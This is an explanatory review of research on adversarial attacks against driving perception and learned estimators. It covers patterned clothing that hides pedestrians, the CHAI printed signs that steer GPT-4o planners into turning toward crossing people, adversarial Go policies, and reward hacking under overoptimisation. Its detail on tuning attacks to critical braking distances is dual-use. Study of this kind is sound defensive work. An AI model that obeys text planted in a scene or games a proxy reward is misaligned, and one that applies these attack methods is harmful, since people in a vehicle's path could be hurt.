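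Suppose f × B is 300 and a pedestrian is 20 metres away, so the true disparity is 15 pixels. If a pattern on her repeats every 5 pixels, shifts of 10, 15 and 20 pixels all match, which correspond to distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres. An error of one repeat is therefore enough to keep the car in the earlier time-to-collision example from braking.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi found that visual patterns could distort distance estimates across several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the system judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The university states that a pattern can also make an obstacle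 seem farther away, which is more dangerous for a person in front, but it gives no success rates and describes no road test of that effect. Rampazzi points out that the stripes of an ordinary fence can cause the same fault without an attacker.

Repetition alone may not be enough to distort the distance estimate. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a plainly repeated pattern was estimated to be 7.1 metres away when it was actually 7 metres away. A small patch contains few repeats, and its edges probably give the software something unique to match. A more structured arrangement made the attack much stronger, which fits the Florida finding that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

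*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) comes closer to a hiding attack. It describes a texture that covers an object and is optimised to make it blend into the background in the depth estimate. In a full driving system, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. Systems with only one camera, which infer distance from learned visual cues, are vulnerable too. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) presents a camouflage texture that covers a whole vehicle and works from many viewpoints. These results are weak evidence about how far away a person in patterned clothes would appear, because a pedestrian is smaller than a vehicle and, unlike a vehicle, changes shape with every step.

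The Florida team also developed fixes. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, the team changed the models instead of adding training examples. A lidar could also expose the error, because it doesn't measure distance by matching two images.

### A sign that overrides caution

Some experimental robots and cars pass their camera images to a vision-language model, which recommends an action. These models can read, so text in the scene can influence the recommendation. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign could make such a model choose a dangerous action despite recognising the danger.

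Burbano and colleagues ran their driving tests on DriveLM, a research system that gives a model six camera views and asks it a series of questions about what is nearby, what will happen next and what the car should do. In one scene, the car is standing at a crosswalk while people cross, and the correct answer is to brake. The researchers inserted a sign into the images and counted a success whenever the model gave the command the attacker wanted. They optimised the sign by querying the model, without access to its parameters. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

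In one example, the model still identified the pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signals, but it recommended a left turn instead of braking. People were crossing in the vehicle's path, but the model's written explanation was that the turn followed the traffic signal.

In the drone test, GPT-4o had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, one empty and one crowded. A sign on the crowded roof made it choose that roof in 72.75% of cases. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 68.1%, as does The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

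Burbano and colleagues then tested the same signs on pictures they had not used to design them. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer with and without a sign. InternVL is a smaller model whose parameters are public.

| Task | Model | Without sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
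| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 52% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points in the driving test. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed signs more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute the second result to its better reading, which would mean that improving this skill made the system easier to attack.

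The driving figures come from stored images. In a physical test, one small robot car blocked another's way, and GPT-4o was given photographs taken under varied lighting. It recommended driving on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with one beside it. One answer included a warning that the car could collide if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. The warning confirms that the model had detected the obstacle, although a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision. In a closed-loop simulation, a drone chose the safe roof in every run without a sign and the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with one, though the hazard was debris rather than people.

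GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DriveLM is not a production system, so the percentages don't apply to current models or to cars on sale. The weakness also depends on the car's design. A separate emergency brake that acts on detected pedestrians and ignores text would still stop the car, unless the language model could override it.

### A value estimate that is wrong until the last move

The clearest evidence on learned estimates of value comes from the board game Go, where players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a leading Go program, has a neural network whose two main outputs are suggested moves and a value estimate, which is the probability of winning from the current position. KataGo learned both by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations and uses the network to judge them.

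Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost. KataGo has complete information about the board throughout, so the error is in how it evaluates the position.

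The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but the search relied on the same faulty estimate.

The attacking program is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, while KataGo is a strong one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Yet one of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacking program's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

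KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further, and it won 47% of games against the hardened version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

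| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New type, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
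| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker almost always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. But no defence withstood every new attack, and the successful attacks often differed only slightly from those the program had already learned to beat. These tests end in May 2024, so they don't measure how vulnerable KataGo is today.

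In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, and what it learns from other groups doesn't carry over to them. A risk estimate trained on ordinary traffic could have similar gaps. Finding one on the road would be harder than in Go, where an attacker can respond to every move and play thousands of practice games against an exact copy of the target.

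### When the system finds the errors itself

Someone had to look for all these errors, but a system's own search can also find such errors. If it searches for the option with the best score from a learned estimator, it will favour options that are good, but also options that the estimator overrates. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a serious error.

Searching more paths can make a planner more dangerous, even if its risk estimator stays the same and nobody tampers with the input. Suppose a planner picks the path with the lowest estimated risk to people, and one path in 1,000 is dangerous but gets a lower risk estimate than any safe path. If the planner compares 10 random paths, it has a 1% chance of picking a dangerous one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 paths and almost 100% with 10,000.

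The best experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers often train them to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on human comparisons to predict how much people will like an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far for that score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been slow, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. This model supplied the labels for training other reward models, called proxies. The experiments optimised language models against a proxy, then used the gold standard to check whether the answers had improved.

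At first both scores rose. With enough optimisation, the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score could keep rising. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model adjusts its parameters to earn more reward, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d).

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between the output probabilities of the current and starting models. The constants α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times as far. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and is back to its starting value when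 d is 7.39.

The two scores were related in a similar way when the language model's parameters stayed fixed and the software generated several answers, then kept the one with the highest proxy score. So choosing among options can be enough to exploit an estimator's errors. Larger language models performed better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

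More recent reward systems have similar problems. Some grade answers against a written list of criteria, and *RubricArmor* (2026) cites findings that models learn to meet the criteria as literally written while the overall quality of their answers falls.

These experiments concern text quality, and no one's safety depended on the score. The argument applies less directly to an ordinary car, because its planner compares a limited set of paths and can't change what a pedestrian is wearing. It is stronger for a system that searches many options or can influence its own estimator's inputs.

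### Can limits and retraining contain the effect?

One response is to limit the optimisation. To keep the language model near its starting point, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" with learned rewards but notes that a stronger penalty reduces it. Stopping early can also work, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true performance may start to fall before the proxy score levels off, so developers need separate evidence of quality to choose a safe stopping point.

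Another approach is to retrain the estimator on what the optimisation finds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), each round added new preference data, retrained the reward model and restarted the language model from its original state. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but each round helped less than the one before, and mismatches remained when the language model moved far from its starting point.

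Results for prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, are more encouraging than those from Go. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other, and the defender's resistance on separate tests rose almost steadily. However, the attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies, so the defender may have faced less variety than real attackers would produce. Training attackers against several defenders at once increased the variety.

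The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need both to improve the reward and to limit how strongly they optimise for it, because weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail under excessive optimisation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that retraining and limits on optimisation can keep the error small over a range that someone has checked against an independent standard. Testers have such a standard for a pedestrian detector, since they know whether they put a dummy in the road. It is much harder to obtain one for an estimate of what people want.

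### Finding a person inside a world model

Some proposals for aligning advanced AI, or making it pursue the goals people intend, require it to identify people in its world model, the internal model it uses to predict events. In one proposal, the AI would identify the person it serves, called the operator, infer her values from her behavior, and choose its actions based on them.

This proposal relies on a mathematical definition of an agent and not on a trained detector. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a utility function U assigns a value to each outcome. The definition measures how well a policy serves U by comparing it with random policies:

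g = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well by U).

If one random policy in 1,000 does as well, g is about 10, and if only one in a million does, it is about 20. The AI would then judge how probable it is that U describes the operator's goals:

probability of U ∝ 2^g × 2^(−K),

where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The formula favours goals that are simple and that the operator's behaviour serves well. A utility function that takes 10 more bits to describe is equally probable if it raises g by 10.

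A printed pattern can't fool this definition the way it fools a detector, because the definition has no learned weights to exploit. But nobody could compute the definition exactly for a realistic world model, so a working version would need approximations. It would also need a classifier to identify the operator among the agents in the world model, and the world model would be learned. Any of these parts could make mistakes, and an AI that searched hard for high-scoring plans might favour plans that exploit those mistakes. For example, it might choose a plan that leads the classifier to mistake something else for the operator. Settling the estimate of the operator's goals before planning starts would prevent that, but it would also preserve any errors in the estimate.

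The definition could also undervalue people even if the software works correctly. It measures how effectively someone pursues goals, so a baby or an unconscious patient might score little better than a random policy. This matters more when the AI has to recognise everyone whose interests count than when it serves one known operator.

Nobody appears to have tested an attack on an estimator of this kind. The proposal's designers built only a small example, with a few possible goals, policies and environments. The results from Go and from reward models make such a failure plausible, but they can't show how likely it is. An example that small could serve as a first test because the exact answer can still be computed. Researchers could let a planner optimise against an approximation and measure how far its choices differ from those based on the exact answer.

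## Simulated driving, from missed frames to collisions

A pattern that hides a pedestrian in most frames may still not cause a collision, because the tracker can estimate her position between detections and the car only has to detect her in time to brake. Researchers can test this by running a whole driving system in a simulator, but few have done so. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that traced an attack to a failure of the vehicle itself. They started with 9,748 search results and kept 21.

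### How long a tracker remembers

Most trackers predict where each object will be in the next frame, then correct the prediction with any detection that matches it. If nothing matches, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position, and it deletes the object after R frames in a row without a match. It accepts a new object after H detections in a row.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended R of two seconds and H of 0.2 seconds, or 60 frames and 6 frames at 30 frames per second. The 98% success rate mentioned earlier comes from 59 frames out of 60. It is only a rough guide. If frames were independent, an attack with 98% success would hide an object for a given 60 frames in a row only about 30% of the time. An attack with 50% success could do so every time if all its successes were consecutive.

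Real systems often drop undetected objects sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an R of 6 frames for Apollo and 5 for Autoware. A lower R clears false objects faster but makes real ones easier to hide.

This setting would have mattered in the slow drive-up test by Cao and colleagues, where the detector missed the person for the last 69 frames. A tracker with a six-frame memory would have deleted the person's track when the car was about 4 metres away, while one with a 60-frame memory would have kept it until about 0.6 metres. At 7 km/h, a car can stop in roughly 0.3 metres.

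Losing a track also delays the response after the object reappears. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) removed the vehicle ahead from a simulated car's lidar detections for more than 0.4 seconds. The car collided in 27.3% of highway runs, and in none without the error. When the vehicle reappeared, the car treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator, so the collision rate is hard to check.

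An attacker can also mislead the tracker by making the detector report an object slightly to one side for a few frames. The tracker then calculates a false velocity, and its prediction drifts away from the real object. Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 recorded clips and nearly always succeeded by altering three consecutive frames, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The targets were vehicles and the changes were digital. After a successful attack, the real object goes untracked for only about 0.2 seconds, and no driving test showed whether that is long enough to cause a crash.

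### The last point at which a car can stop

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. To make the car hit something, an attack has to keep the object out of the tracker until the car is closer than this. Success at long range is useless if the tracker picks up the object before that point, and success at short range comes too late.

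Among other attacks, Wang and colleagues tested a printed stop sign designed to fool YOLOv3. The detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and its tracker drops the sign after six misses in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of six in a row starting at a given frame would be 0.096⁶, or about 8 in 10 million. At 20 frames per second, the car covers those 5 metres in about seven frames, so a run of six could start at only two of them.

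The cut-off is less sharp for a pedestrian than for a stop sign. A car that starts braking from 30 mph when it is 12 metres from her can't stop in time, but it slows to about 13 mph before it hits her. A simulation that counts only collisions treats this the same as an impact at full speed. A tracker could also lose her after braking has begun, and the car might then release the brakes.

### Why misses come in runs

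Real frames are not independent, since each looks much like the last. If a detector missed every frame in 9.6% of approaches and none in the others, it would miss 9.6% of frames overall, but the chance of six misses in a row would be 9.6%, compared with 8 in 10 million if frames were independent. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes.

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from recorded driving in which a detector lost a tracked car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the lidar's light. A tracker that assumed independent misses, each with a probability of 5%, would have cut its estimated probability that the car was still there from 0.999 to about 0.11. A tracker that allowed for lasting causes of misses would have estimated 0.875. Assuming independence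 therefore makes attacks look weaker than they are and can make a tracker drop real objects too soon.

Detectors can also miss an object for many frames without an attack. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded scene in which a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose basing safety requirements on dangerous sequences of errors instead of errors in single frames. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

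Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the length of the gaps separately from the miss rate. They replaced Apollo's perception software with a two-state model that switches at random between detecting an object and missing it. If the model leaves the "missing" state with probability a per frame and enters it with probability b, then

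miss rate = b / (a + b) and average gap = 1/a frames.

At 20 frames per second, a miss rate of 20% can mean detection gaps that average 2 seconds (a = 0.025, b = 0.00625) or just over one frame (a = 0.8, b = 0.2).

When Apollo followed another vehicle, the length of the gaps in detection affected safety much more than the miss rate did. Detecting the vehicle more than about 75% of the time did not reduce collisions further. But when a pedestrian crossed the road and the tracker kept losing her and starting again, Apollo could not estimate her speed, failed to predict that she would enter its path and did not brake. This resembles the Tempe crash. Short gaps are therefore fairly harmless when the object is already in the car's path, but they can be dangerous when the car has to predict where a person is going.

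### High success rates and no violations

Wang and colleagues tested five pairings of a published attack with a detector, using stop signs, a common target in this research. They printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They calculated how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range, using at least 400 frames per range. In the simulator, they randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the miss rate for that distance. The rest of the system included a standard tracker and a planner from Apollo. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

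At speeds where the car stopped reliably without an attack, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. One attack, on YOLOv2, had an overall success rate of 71.2%, but this is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Without an attack, YOLOv2 still missed the sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same distances, and never detected it beyond 20 metres.

The result also depends on hard braking. At 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the existing attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Random deletion probably produced shorter gaps than real footage would have, which makes violations less likely. But some production cars remember a sign once they have recognised it, which would make the attack harder. With only ten runs, finding no violations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

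Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier methods gave equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. But the sign looks small in most frames of a real approach, because its apparent size grows slowly while the car is far away. They designed the new attacks to account for this, to focus on distances at which a miss could still prevent the car from stopping, or both. The table shows the results for YOLOv2 at 25 mph.

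| Design | Success at all distances | Success at critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Realistic sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| Critical distances only | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

With realistic sizes, the overall success rate rose by only 3 points, but the car went from never crossing the line to crossing it in nine runs out of ten. The overall rate therefore poorly predicts what the car will do.

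### Pedestrians in the same simulator

Hiding a pedestrian caused collisions even with the original 2019 adversarial T-shirt pattern, which Wang and colleagues added digitally to footage of real people. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with that pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The rates varied widely with speed and detector, as shown in the table, where each rate comes from ten runs.

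| Detector | Pattern | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Existing | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | Existing | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | Existing | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 70% | 80% | 90% |

A faster car must detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the pattern works better, so collisions increase with speed. The YOLOv5 results also show that success averaged over all distances is a poor guide to collisions. The existing pattern hid the pedestrian 53% of the time on average, and the redesigned one 56%. But the redesigned pattern raised the rate between 10 and 15 metres from 17% to 62%, and the average collision rate rose from 23% to 80%.

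Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian without the pattern, so some of the collisions might have happened without the attack. In the stop-sign tests, they excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because the car did not reliably stop at those speeds even without an attack. Leaving out the same three combinations of detector and speed here lowers the averages to 23% for the existing pattern and 73% for the redesigned one. This correction is rough, since a detector may find people at different distances from signs. It suggests that the existing T-shirt was less dangerous than it appears from the 47% average, but that the redesigned one is still a serious threat to this simulated car.

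The simulation also favored the attack. The attack was computed on the same detector that the car used, the pattern did not have to work after being printed, and the car had no lidar or radar to check the camera against.

### Emergency brakes and a simulated driver

Most cars on sale have emergency braking and a driver who can intervene. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how many accidents these would prevent in a simulated car running OpenPilot, open-source software that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. The car approached slower vehicles at 50 mph. The simulation included no pedestrians, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

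Chen and colleagues changed the network's output rather than putting a patch in the scene. The vehicle ahead was still detected but seemed 10 to 38 metres farther away, with the largest error at the shortest distances. They took the sizes of the errors from work on an attack that alters the live camera feed, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. A printed pattern might not produce errors as large. A second attack distorted the steering, and a third combined both.

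Depending on the test, the emergency brake was off, used the same false distance as OpenPilot, or used an independent sensor that the attack did not affect. The simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. Some tests also limited how sharply OpenPilot could accelerate or brake. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an accident, usually out of 120 runs.

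| Protection | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driver | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Driver and command limits | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| Emergency brake, shared data | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Emergency brake, independent sensor | 0% | 59% | 58% |
| Driver, limits and brake, shared data | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and brake, independent sensor | 0% | 47% | 48% |
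| Learned recovery model | 68% | 60% | 77% |

Chen and colleagues say the driver prevented 40% of accidents, which gives the 60% for the driver alone. Their separate figures for collisions and lane departures add up to only 52%, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

The independent sensor made the largest difference. The brake prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it used shared data and calculated its time to collision from the false distance. However, this brake acts very early, applying 90% of its force when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, which is 5.9 seconds at 50 mph. The brake that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated waited until 1.2 seconds, and a later brake might not prevent every collision even with perfect data.

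Against the combined attack, the driver alone did better than any combination that included the brake. Chen and colleagues explain that the brake had priority over the driver, even though the situation often needed the driver to steer. Against the steering attack, cutting the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second increased the share of accidents prevented from 48% to 78%.

Without any attack or added protection, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. It also stopped detecting the vehicle ahead from about 2 metres away and accelerated into it. The 100% accident rate therefore reflects OpenPilot's weaknesses as well as the attack.

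### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

In an appearing attack from February 2026, movement determined whether misleading the software also changed what the car did. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, dressed two simulated pedestrians in shirts that each carried half of a picture of a red flower, altered so that a detector would recognise a stop sign in it. From the car's camera, the halves lined up into one larger pattern. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer.

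| Pedestrians and shirts | Full stops for a false sign, standing | Full stops, walking |
|---|---|---|
| One, altered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, altered flower | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two, ordinary flower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Two, plain shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The evidence that walking mattered is fairly good. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 5 against 0 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence that the adversarial alteration mattered is weak. A gap as large as 5 against 3 would occur by chance about 65% of the time, so an ordinary red flower may be enough without the alteration.

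The car stopped only when the pair walked, even though the driving software mistakenly reported a stop sign more often when they stood still, an average of 25.8 times per run compared with 22.3. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair gave the car repeated reasons to slow down before the junction, which made a full stop more likely. The software also reported the walking pedestrians less often when they wore the altered flower, 1.6 times per run compared with 4.6 in plain shirts. The pattern may have partly hidden the people as well as causing the false sign reports, although here the result was an unnecessary stop and not a collision.

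The choice of software limits how widely the result applies. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that only one of 27 available driving programs stopped properly at stop signs, and they tested the attack on that one. That program also sometimes reported stop signs at the junction when no pedestrians were present.

### What the simulators leave out

The stop-sign, T-shirt and OpenPilot simulations all inserted errors after the detection step. This makes a test easy to repeat, but glare, rain and motion blur can't affect the pattern during the drive. Braking changes the car's distance from the pedestrian but doesn't, for example, tilt the camera as it would when the front of a real car dips. The flower study drew the pattern in the scene, so its result depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces cloth and light. None of these studies repeated its driving test with a real car.

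Some newer systems also have no separate tracker to fool, because their planners use a single network to turn sensor data into a path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four of these planners using recorded drives. On one recording, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random texture left collision rates unchanged. These percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so the increase may be only from two collisions to four. In one comparison over a larger set of recordings, the collision rate was 13.6% with a fixed patch and 38.4% when the attack could alter each frame separately, which a person wearing a printed pattern can't do.

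## Tests on production vehicles, with and without an attacker

A production car may react differently from a public detector or a simulated car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on production cars. The group, which includes the team behind the stop-sign simulations, again used signs instead of people.

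### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the US. They don't say which car gave which result, partly because of an agreement with the manufacturers. Each car shows the driver the signs it recognises. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

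The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on research models other than the ones they were made for. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results as stickers for the signs. Testing the six sets of stickers against five functions gave 30 combinations. A driver approached each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

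The stickers worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

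The attack with the best record on research models had no effect in these tests, although its inventors had reported success against one unnamed commercial car. Two of the six sets of stickers succeeded, both against the stop-sign function of the car that reads stop signs and speed limits. The same car read speed limits correctly under all six. An attacker without the carmaker's model can therefore sometimes defeat a production system reliably, but results on research models are a poor guide to which systems are vulnerable.

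With only three runs per combination, finding no success is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, if the runs are independent. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to recognise the sign during each run, and that no combination gave mixed results. That makes a high success rate that the tests missed unlikely, at least in that light and at that speed. The tests also measured only what the cars displayed, not whether they would brake.

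### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past its former position. After 60 seconds, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, and they cleared it from memory only when they passed the spot. By comparison, a tracker usually deletes an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

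With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, because one sighting is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. If the car has m separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities f₁ to fₘ, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

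Suppose an approach contains 20 independent moments. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of success at each moment hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, while an appearing attack with a 10% chance at each moment produces a false sign at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The number of chances depends on speed. It is roughly

m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest sighting it can store. If d is 45 metres and t is one second, a car has about 20 chances at 5 mph but only four at 25 mph. With four chances, the same hiding attack would succeed 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. The low speed on the car park roof therefore probably favoured the cars, and the stickers might have done better on a real street.

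The formula also assumes that the moments are independent, but the simulations showed that misses tend to come in runs. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time, so the true figure is between 12% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues then reprinted the stickers, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and this time tested them on public detectors. They calculated each attack's success with and without a memory for signs, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph and values of t up to one second. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

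| Attack | Model known, average per frame | Model known, with memory | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly over one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, where a car that remembers signs would almost certainly have stored it. Memory helped appearing attacks. When Wang and colleagues accounted for it, SIB's appearing version succeeded 64.2% of the time in transfer, about five times as often as its hiding version.

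Memory can't be the whole reason the production cars resisted the attacks, since the one car without memory withstood them all and the car that failed had it. The cars may use detectors that differ more from the substitutes than research models differ from one another, but their software is closed, so outsiders can't check.

UC Irvine (2025), where the group worked, announced that stickers could hide signs from some vehicles and make false ones appear to others. The group's tests on production cars covered only hiding attacks. It tested appearing attacks with printed posters and public detectors, so the claim that they would work on production cars is a prediction.

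### Would a car remember a pedestrian?

A sign stays where it is, so a car can safely store its position. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h moves 1.4 metres every second, so after three seconds she is more than four metres from where the car last detected her, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A car that still treated her old position as occupied would brake for an empty road and might ignore her new position.

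A car has to rely on its tracker's short memory for pedestrians, so an attacker doesn't need to hide a pedestrian for the whole approach. In this respect, a pedestrian should be easier to hide than a sign.

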